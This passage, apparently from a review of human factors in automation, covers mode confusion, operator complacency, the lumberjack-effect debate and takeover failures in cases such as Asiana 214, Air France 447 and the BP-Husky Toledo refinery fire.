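Engineers can look for potential mode confusion before anyone operates the system. They model the system as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states and rules for moving between them, and the operator's understanding as a second, usually simpler, finite-state machine. Then they run the two models together and search for situations in which the models don't match.

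Let $q$ be the machine's state and $p$ the mode the operator believes is active. When an event $e$ occurs, such as a button press or a timeout, both can change:

$$(q, p) \rightarrow (\delta(q,e),\ \mu(p,e))$$

- $\delta$ is the machine's rule for its next state.
- $\mu$ is the operator's rule for updating the belief. If the operator does not notice an event, the belief stays the same.
- $\pi(q)$ is the belief that would be correct when the machine is in state $q$.

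The design allows mode confusion if some sequence of events leads from the starting pair to a pair where $p \neq \pi(q)$. A program called a model checker can try every sequence and report the shortest one that produces a disagreement.

Suppose the tank's controller has three states:

- **Automatic:** the controller drives the valve.
- **Transfer pending:** the operator has pressed the manual button, but the controller still drives the valve while it waits for the manual station to confirm that it is ready.
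- **Manual:** the operator drives the valve.

If the confirmation arrives within 10 seconds, the controller switches to manual. Otherwise the request lapses and the controller returns to automatic. Pressing the automatic button returns the controller to automatic from any state.

The operator has a two-state model in which the manual button gives manual control and the automatic button gives automatic control. The operator does not know about the pending state and notices neither the confirmation nor the timeout. The correct belief during a pending transfer is "automatic", because the controller still controls the valve.

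Three machine states and two beliefs make six possible pairs. The search starts with both in automatic and reaches four of them:

| Machine | Operator's belief | What leads to this pair | Correct belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Starting point | Yes |
| Transfer pending | Manual | The operator presses the manual button | No, for up to 10 seconds |
| Manual | Manual | The station confirms in time | Yes |
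| Automatic | Manual | The request lapses | No, with no time limit |

The shortest sequence that leads to the lasting confusion is that the operator presses the manual button and the request then lapses. From then on, the operator may press the arrow keys trying to move the valve but change the target level instead. Bumpless transfer makes this harder to notice because the valve stays still at the moment of transfer, whether the transfer succeeds or fails.

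A designer can test remedies on the same model. If the transfer always takes effect immediately, the pending state and both disagreements disappear. A lamp that shows whether the operator or the controller is controlling the valve also removes both disagreements, provided that the operator checks it after every event. During a pending transfer, the operator would then correctly believe that the controller is in automatic, but could not predict whether control was about to pass. A third indication, "transfer pending", would provide that information. A lamp wired to the button removes neither disagreement, because it shows "manual" in both cases.

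The same description fits Asiana 214. The pilot's mental model had no rule for the autothrottle's change to hold mode, so he still believed the automation was controlling airspeed after the change. Three actions were enough to produce this mismatch: selecting flight level change, disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers to idle.

### What the method found in autopilots

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) applied this approach to the autopilot of a modern airliner. They checked whether the pilot's model could show the wrong mode, omit a mode change that the machine could make, or include one that it could not. They found that if the pilot selected a new altitude while the autopilot was already levelling off at the old one, the autopilot might level off at the new altitude or continue past it, and the pilot did not have enough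 information to predict which.

*Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an error that a crew made in an MD-88 airliner simulator. The crew was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot began to level off, which also cancelled the armed setting. Almost immediately, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of its levelling mode. Because the level-off was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet.

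In Rushby's analysis, the pilot's simple and reasonable model was that the autopilot, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Rushby gave this model and a simplified autopilot to a model checker, which found the sequence automatically. Because he already knew about the problem, the result shows that the method can find a known surprise, but it is weaker evidence of how many unknown ones the method would catch in a new design.

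Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014) later combined model checking with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*. They studied a Tarom Airbus A310 that pitched up steeply and stalled on approach to Paris in 1994, before the crew recovered. The aircraft had exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, which caused the automation to change mode and try to climb to an altitude the crew had set for an aborted landing. Both methods identified this unexpected behaviour. Model checking is good at covering many combinations of events, while simulation can show how quickly a particular combination develops and how the pilot must respond.

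### What the models leave out

A model checker proves that a disagreement is possible in the model, but it does not show how likely the disagreement is. Two of the four pairs in the tank example are disagreements, but this doesn't mean the operator is wrong half the time, since the manual station might fail to confirm once in ten transfers or once in ten thousand. The model also does not distinguish harmless disagreements from dangerous ones unless the analyst adds the plant's behaviour. On Asiana 214, the disagreement did no harm until the aircraft needed more thrust.

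The result also depends on the mental model the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes an operator who knows about the pending state and watches for the confirmation, the analyst will find no confusion. Analysts can build the mental model from manuals, training material or interviews, but a real operator may have learned something different, or may know the rule and forget it under pressure.

Incident reports are often little help in studying mode confusion. The draft notice on Arkansas also covered a 2003 shutdown at the Callaway plant in Missouri, where the reactor stopped sustaining its chain reaction and operators took almost two hours to insert the control rods. An NRC engineer objected that the notice did not establish whether the operators had recognized what was happening. The official reply in Criscione's *Non-Concurrence Process* was that the relevant information for other plants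 was what the operators did, not what they thought. An analyst would need both kinds of information to model the operators' confusion.

Analysts also find it hard to decide which lapses of attention the model should allow. A model in which the operator always reads the mode display would not capture what happened on Asiana 214, where three pilots overlooked a correct display. If the operator can miss any indication at any time, almost every design with more than one mode fails the test. The analyst has to choose an assumption between these extremes, and the model checker cannot determine whether it is realistic.

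Some causes of confusion may not be in the model. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a spoken reply changed what the technician believed, while the rod station did not change. A model with only buttons and automatic mode changes would leave this out. Adding more detail makes the search harder, since 30 independent on/off settings give more than a billion combinations. Analysts therefore simplify, so a search that finds no disagreement rules it out only for the simplified machine and the operator they assumed.

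## Whether operators notice, and whether more automation makes takeover worse

Unlike model checking, experiments can measure how often people overlook a correct display, as the pilots of Asiana 214 did. Psychologists give people automation that fails and record who notices the failure, how soon, and what they do next. Many of these experiments also vary the degree of automation to test whether people take over less well when the automation does more.

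### Why people miss the failures of a reliable system

Bainbridge pointed out that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, fades quickly. Nuclear operators also have a lot to watch. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, notes that a typical control room may have over 8,000 displays and controls, including more than 1,000 alarm tiles.

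Expectation can make a failure hard to recognize even when the operator is looking straight at it. Suppose the level reading on the storage tank looks slightly odd. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller has failed, before the operator takes the odd reading into account. Afterwards, the probability is

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{P(\text{odd} \mid \text{failed})\,p}{P(\text{odd} \mid \text{failed})\,p + P(\text{odd} \mid \text{working})\,(1-p)}$$

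Suppose an odd reading appears in 90% of failures and in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. The probability that an odd reading means a failure is 91% if the controller has failed on one check in ten, but just under 1% if it has failed on one check in 10,000. An operator who ignores odd readings from the more reliable controller will be right about 99 times in 100, but will miss the real failure.

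Reliance means leaving a task to the automation without checking its work. A crew that compares the tank's two level gauges every ten minutes makes about 52,600 comparisons a year. If the transmitter sticks once a year, nearly all of those comparisons find nothing, and each one takes attention from other work. Some reduction in checking is therefore reasonable when the automation is good. Researchers often call checking too little "complacency", which sounds like a criticism of the operator's character. How much is too little depends on how serious the consequences of a missed failure would be and on what else the operator has to do.

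### Complacency in a flight simulator

Competition for attention was decisive in the experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while automation monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions that the automation missed. The share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

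After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, both groups caught the misses very efficiently.

People stopped checking when they had something else to do and no sign that the automation's performance was changing. Boredom alone therefore does not explain the result, at least over half an hour. Nor does a good record alone, because the constant condition included automation that was consistently poor. The accidents fit this pattern. The captain of China Airlines 006 was concentrating on the airspeed while the autopilot approached its limit, and the Asiana pilots were busy trying to lose height.

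The experiment was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the automation missed malfunctions often enough for people to learn that it could miss them. A plant operator may wait years for the first failure, and people are usually worse at detecting an automated system's first failure than later ones. An experiment with many failures per session may therefore overstate how alert operators would be in a plant.

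### Slower decisions after a failure

An operator who notices the failure can still be out of the loop, having lost track of the process or lost practice in controlling it after a period of monitoring. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

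People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and where it was heading, took longer to decide. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the expert system was working. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness better than full automation.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received, but thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out where they are and what lies ahead, but someone watching a program choose can follow along without doing so. If this explanation is right, making operators look at the displays more often would not fully solve the problem, because they can look at a reading without using it.

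### The lumberjack effect

If passive monitoring makes operators less ready to take over, more automation should make the problem worse. This prediction is half of the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the effect as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but harms performance more when it fails.

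The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment instead. They gave two conditions different ranks if the difference between them was statistically significant and the same rank if it was not. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. With no ties among the degrees of automation, it is

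$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N(N-T)}}$$

- $N$ is the number of pairs of conditions.
- $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher.
- $D$ is the number in which it scored lower.
- $T$ is the number of ties.

If an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and results are better with the highest than with the other two, which tie, then two of the three pairs differ and $\tau = 2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 0.82$. If an experiment has only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1, whatever its size. Tau therefore measures how consistently results improve or worsen with more automation, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse a takeover will be.

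| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of more automation for routine performance is well supported. Nine experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of them found that more automation made it worse. Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the strongest effects, with a tau of −0.84 for both manual performance and awareness. The evidence on awareness was mixed, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding a gain.

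The significance tests were also lenient because they were one-sided, counting only effects in the predicted direction. The probability of getting an average at least this negative by chance was 0.03 for performance after a failure and just under 0.05 for awareness. Two-sided tests would double these to about 0.06 and 0.10. The workload result was not significant even on the one-sided test.

The team found a much stronger pattern in six experiments comparing automation that helps people understand the situation with automation that also chooses or carries out the action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing actions if a takeover would be critical. This advice is sensible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but at least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a failure,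 so the −0.90 comes from at most four.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

### Tests with nuclear operators

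Jamieson and Skraaning had reason to doubt that the students' results would carry over to plants. They had reanalysed four simulator studies, three of them from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where researchers study professional operators in realistic control rooms. They presented the reanalysis in 2018 in slides titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power. It carried out the control tasks and did basic monitoring, while the operators stepped in when plant systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers expected them to fall out of the loop and looked for signs that they had:

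1. They collected data on awareness and task performance, along with simulator logs, video and interviews with the crews. A process expert also watched each run and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost track of the plant.
2. They searched the data for outliers, which they treated as possible out-of-the-loop events.
3. Experts reviewed these events. They judged that the crew was still in the loop in 127 of them and probably out of the loop in 17.
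4. Experts then examined the 17 in detail to see whether any were genuine.

After this last review, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent. This counts against the lumberjack effect, since highly automated work with an unfamiliar system should have produced them. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not show whether the same crews would have done better with less of it. It varied staffing, displays, scenario difficulty and how much information the automation gave about its own activity. The result also depends on the experts' ability to recognize a crew that has lost track of what is happening, which is hard to do by observation if the crew keeps following its procedures.

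Another Halden study, from 1998, raised a problem with the idea of a degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices did. One of their measures was the number of actions by controllers, protection systems and automatic programs, minus the number of times operators had to replace them by hand. Others used durations instead of counts. Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification of a scenario, depending on the formula.

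Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report that describes airlines that first defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. Several dropped it after gaining experience, because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in ways that do not form a single scale.

The other two studies, both from 2002, compared computerized procedures with different degrees of automation. One used a simulator owned by the French power company Électricité de France. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or how well people dealt with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged as weaknesses that the participants were mostly engineers instead of licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the procedure system.

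The second experiment, at Halden, used licensed crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) presented it as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of automated support. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, though the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

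Operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop when procedures were more automated. These effects were statistically clearer than the improvement in awareness.

### The dispute over the Halden result

Wickens and Onnasch's team disputed the 2020 study on five points. Their most important objection was that the procedure system had kept working. The crews were using it to test the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a relief valve that did not close. According to the lumberjack account, the danger comes when people lose help they have come to depend on, or when the help is wrong. For a test of this account, Wickens and colleagues would have wanted the procedure system to stop working or suggest a wrong step. They noted that a more capable aid that keeps working might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

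This criticism seems right if the experiment is treated as a test of the lumberjack effect. But plant owners also need to know whether heavily automated procedures leave crews less able to deal with a broken valve, and the experiment showed no sign of this.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators answered a questionnaire about which plant variables were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The answers also depend partly on general knowledge of the plant, which any licensed operator has. In more established methods, experimenters pause the simulation and ask operators for current values. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire in their slides, arguing that scores had changed with the scenario in other experiments. That shows the questionnaire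 measures something, but a crew could score well on it without knowing what the plant was doing.

The experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If every crew works at both of two degrees of automation, an ordinary test on eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter in a plant. Low power cannot explain the apparent rise in awareness, because the experiment detected it, so the objection to the questionnaire matters more for that result.

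The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off as a whole. This matters less to readers interested mainly in takeovers, because the prediction about failures can be tested separately.

Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too readily. Those ratings, which came from the questions most directly about being out of the loop, supported the lumberjack effect. Before their performance gets worse, experienced operators may sense that they have less spare capacity. But they may also dislike a new system for other reasons, and their ratings could reflect either.

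In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues considered it an open question whether the effect holds for professionals, and called for more experiments of the same kind.

Larger experiments would help, and so would analysing the results with Bayes factors. The Halden studies used ordinary significance tests, which can fail to find an effect but can't measure the evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor measures this evidence by dividing the probability of the data if there is no effect by their probability if there is an effect of the predicted kind. A value of 10 would be strong evidence against the lumberjack effect in that setting, while a value near 1 would be little evidence either way.

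### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the relief valve led to a wider debate about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that researchers define the term too narrowly or too broadly, leaving it unclear which failures can test a prediction. They proposed three main categories. An elementary failure is the breakdown of an isolated part of the automation. A systemic failure arises from the way equipment, logic and functions work together. The third is a breakdown in the interaction between people and automation, for example because the design hides a mode.

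Most laboratory experiments use elementary failures, in which an aid stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. The accidents and incidents described so far are more varied:

| Case | What went wrong | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Rancho Seco | The control system lost its power supply | Elementary |
| Refinery column, 1975 | A plugged tap fed a false pressure to the controller and the alarm | Systemic |
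| Asiana 214 | The autothrottle stopped controlling airspeed and the pilots did not realize | Interaction |
| China Airlines 006 | The autopilot hid a growing imbalance until it reached its limit | Systemic or interaction |

China Airlines 006 fits two categories because the autopilot worked as designed, but the design concealed how close the autopilot was to its limit. Such overlaps make it hard to count failures by type.

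The Boeing 737 MAX accidents in Indonesia and Ethiopia show why the definition matters. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to a stall. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original version acted when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions lasted. On both flights the sensor reading was false, so MCAS acted as programmed, but in a situation its designers had not intended.

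van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators mainly care about what the automation does for them, so they see a failed sensor as a failure of the automation, even though an engineer could say that the automation here worked. The designers had expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as a runaway trim motor, which pilots had a checklist for. But the bad sensor that triggered MCAS also set off other alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were already trying to diagnose those when MCAS began to act. In most laboratory experiments, by contrast, nothing else goes wrong when the aid fails.

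The type of failure probably also affects whether more automation makes a takeover harder. After a complete breakdown like the one at Rancho Seco, the crew has to do all the work the automation was doing, so the burden grows with the degree of automation. With a false reading, the crew mainly has to realize that the automation is wrong. They need an independent source of information to do so, such as the local gauge at the refinery, which a plant could have at any degree of automation. The meta-analysis measured manual performance only after complete breakdowns, so its results apply most directly to cases like Rancho Seco.

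Others doubt that a better classification would do much to prevent accidents. According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main task of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as people draw the system's boundary more widely. A classification could still help engineers find hazards when they test a system before use.

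### Keeping the operator engaged

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports an Idaho National Laboratory experiment in which the automation itself failed. The experiment used a mock chemical plant simple enough for people with little training to run, and compared manual control, full automation and two arrangements in between. In the intermediate arrangement, the automation proposed actions, the operator chose one, and the automation carried it out. In the adaptable arrangement, operators could hand any of four main tasks to the automation or do them themselves.

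The results matched the lumberjack effect. More automation kept the process in range better during normal operation, but led to poorer awareness and poorer control after a fault. With the intermediate arrangement, people managed faults about as well as under manual control.

The team had hoped that adaptable automation would combine the advantages of both, since operators could choose where to stay involved. In normal operation it came closer to full automation than the intermediate arrangement did, but it was no better for awareness or for handling faults. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 101 psychology students, had also found no difference between the two. One possible reason is that operators who can delegate a task tend to do so when they are busy, and then have the same trouble monitoring it as anyone else.

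Adaptive automation adjusts its own share of the work in real time, in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. It could, for example, hand the tank's valve back to an operator who has had little to do for an hour. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the NRC, found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognize failures and recover from them, though few experiments had tested this.

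In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people kept checking automation whose reliability changed every 10 minutes. This suggests why adaptive automation might work, since a change in who does the task could also prompt people to check, without making the automation any less reliable. But adaptive automation also creates new chances for the errors described earlier. When the machine changes the division of work by itself, the operator has to notice an indirect mode change. Each time it returns a task to the operator, the operator also makes a small takeover, which needs a smooth transfer and a process in reasonable balance.

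O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation works better when it follows the etiquette that members of a human crew use with each other. For example, a considerate crew member would not hand over control of a valve in the middle of an alarm. They also found little guidance on the details for designers, or for the regulators who review such systems.

A simpler way to keep operators involved is to make the machine wait for approval. Watkins and colleagues compared this arrangement, called operation by consent, with operation by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless the operator objects. In two experiments at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and carried out simulated emergency procedures.

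Operation by exception sped up responses on some tasks but did not reliably reduce workload. Workload and the feeling of time pressure sometimes increased, especially on the simpler tasks. This may be because the machine sets the pace when operators have to review each action before the machine carries it out. People who expected automation to be perfect experienced higher workload, and their performance varied more. Average trust did not differ between the two arrangements.

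These results weaken a common argument for more automation, that it frees operators to monitor the whole plant. They provide less evidence of how well the operators would have taken over after a complete breakdown, because the main comparisons were of workload, speed and trust while the crews followed procedures.

None of the Halden, Idaho or NRC experiments tested a controller that learns from data and changes its behaviour over time. Operators of such a controller would have to keep revising their idea of what it normally does. In the 1993 study, changes every 10 minutes kept people alert. If a controller changed slowly over months, its operators might notice as little as they would with one that never changed, while their knowledge of it went out of date.

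## Diagnosis and hand control after a sudden handover

An operator who knows that control has passed must diagnose what has failed and what condition the plant is in, while controlling the plant by hand to keep it within safe limits. Both tasks need attention. Unsteady hand control makes the readings harder to interpret, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the operator to adjust the controls in the wrong direction.

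The usual advice is to steady the plant first and diagnose the fault afterwards, which relies on operators being able to steady it before they understand what is wrong. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 had to steady their aircraft without that understanding, and they lost control of it within a minute.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so that the aircraft can compute its airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, the autopilot and automatic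 thrust control disconnected, and the flight control law changed.

The flight control law sets how the computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, within safe limits whatever the pilot does. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Air France 447 changed to a version of "alternate law" that lacked this protection.

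The flying task was modest. In alternate law the stick controlled roll directly, so the pilot had to make small corrections to keep the wings level. In pitch, the aircraft would practically hold level flight if he left the stick alone. The aircraft also needed more thrust, because the automatic thrust control had been slowing it slightly and left the engines at 84% of their reference fan speed when level flight required 95%.

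| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft rolls 8° right in two seconds | Pilot flying says "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and back |
| 2:10:10 | Stall warning sounds briefly | Pilot flying barely reacts |
| 2:10:16 | Nose is rising towards 11° | Other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:23 | Climb rate reaches about 6,000 feet a minute | Other pilot is reading out failure messages |
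| 2:10:36 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, near 37,000 feet | Pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft still climbs |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | Pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots | Pilot flying is still pulling |
| About 2:11:42 | Aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40° | Captain returns |
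| 2:14:28 | Aircraft hits the ocean | |

The instrument failure that led to the takeover lasted about a minute. When it ended, the aircraft was close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet. It hit the sea more than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. The blocked probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, turbulence had just lowered the nose, and he was correcting the roll with movements that were much too large. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll or the failure messages, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The climb used up speed that the aircraft needed at that height.

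Both pilots noticed within about 11 seconds that something was wrong with the speed displays. They never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which called for them to control pitch and thrust directly. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the failure display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. None of these messages had appeared in the pilots' simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier.

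The crew never mentioned the stall warning, and several things could have led them to miss or disbelieve it. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The flight director had disappeared and come back in a different mode that called for a climb. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the pilots' training had also linked shaking with excessive speed.

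After the aircraft stalled, the stall warning became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped again. The captain returned just as the warning stopped and did not know what had happened in the previous minute and a half.

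Other crews had diagnosed the same failure poorly but still landed safely. The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and often thought the stall warning made no sense. Some controlled pitch and thrust before doing anything else. The known earlier events had not involved large departures from the flight path, so a crew could apparently get through a minute without reliable airspeed readings or a diagnosis by keeping the aircraft nearly level. On Air France 447, the climb created a second emergency while the crew was still trying to understand the first.

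The BEA described this as a "common failure mode" in how designers rely on crews. Designers assume that the crew will first control the flight path and then find the right procedure. If a surprised crew loses control at the start, it may also lose the chance to diagnose the problem.

### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, though accident reports often combine them. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention jumps to the source, usually for no more than a few seconds. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected. It can occur without a sudden stimulus, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits. The autopilot's disconnection alarm could have startled the pilots of Air France 447 into their first abrupt inputs, but their four minutes of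 confusion are more consistent with surprise.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise stall recovery in a moving simulator, then recover from one stall they expected and one they did not. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery steps when the stall was a surprise, although they had just practised them.

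Stephen Casner and colleagues had found something similar in 2013 with 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded consistently to stalls, wind shear and engine failures presented as they were in training, but their responses were slower and varied more when the same events came unexpectedly. Passing a check whose events the pilot expects is therefore weak evidence of how that pilot will handle a real takeover. The copilots of Air France 447 had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared the response.

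Landman's group then tested whether training could reduce the problem. In a 2018 experiment, two small groups of pilots practised the same kinds of control problems. One group faced them in a predictable form, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what would come next. The second group did better in a surprise test on an unfamiliar problem. The test came soon after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

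A 2020 experiment by the same group had a more mixed result. Some of the pilots learned a short drill for dealing with startle and surprise, in which they calmed themselves and took stock of the situation before deciding what to do. They made better decisions than a control group but handled the most immediate problems less well. A drill that helps with diagnosis can evidently take attention away from hand control when it is most needed.

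### Alarm floods

In a process plant, a single fault can disturb dozens of variables, each with its own alarm. A reading that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for alarms arriving faster than an operator can deal with them, usually more than 10 in 10 minutes for one operator. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, describes 20 to 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with". It considers operators very likely to stop using the alarm system if there are more than 100.

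On 20 September 2022, two brothers who worked at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, died in a fire after almost 12 hours of alarm flooding. The account below comes from *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil into lighter and heavier products. Naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, collected in a drum connected to the top of the tower. On the morning of the accident, a pipe carrying naphtha broke and operators shut down the unit it fed. They also put a second unit, the coker gas plant, into what they called bypass, which closed the valve that let liquid naphtha into the plant but left its gas pipes open. Naphtha from the crude tower could then flow only to a storage tank.

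The crude tower was unstable for the rest of the day. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting it down or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided to do neither. One of them summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift arrived at about 4:30 p.m. with no guidance on how to run the tower in this condition. Two operators worked at a console that normally had one, and one of them had less than a month's experience of running it alone.

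| Time (p.m.) | Action from the control room | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:56 to 5:10 | Stop all light crude, about a third of the feed | Reduce the amount of naphtha | Pumps replaced it with heavy crude, which upset the tower about 40 minutes later |
| 5:41 | Open the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant | The naphtha drum was about to overflow and trip a compressor | A tower in the gas plant filled and overflowed through an open gas pipe |
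| 6:17 | Tell outside staff to drain the fuel gas drum quickly | Its high-level alarms had sounded | Naphtha kept flowing in |
| 6:27 | Order a shutdown of the refinery | Smoke was coming from furnaces and boilers | The naphtha valve stayed open |
| 7:04 | Close the naphtha valve | An operator realized where the liquid came from | The fire had started 18 minutes earlier |

The fuel gas drum supplied furnaces and boilers and normally held almost no liquid. Naphtha was entering it at more than 18,700 barrels a day, about twice as fast as it could drain to the refinery's closed flare system. The outside staff opened more valves. Opening one of them disturbed a level gauge, which then read zero and gave the false impression that the drum was emptying. The brothers then removed a flange and released the liquid onto the ground. They may have thought, as some of their colleagues did, that it was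 a water-based solution. The vapour reached a furnace and ignited at 6:46.

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every 10 minutes. During the night shift the 10-minute count ranged from 24 to 281, which at its peak was about one alarm every two seconds. The fuel gas drum's first high-level alarm came at 6:10. An operator called the outside staff about seven minutes later, and about 55 alarms sounded in that time. The operator remembered feeling overwhelmed: "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

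The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. The alarm sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden, or "shelved", the two high-level alarms on the gas plant's overflowing tower.

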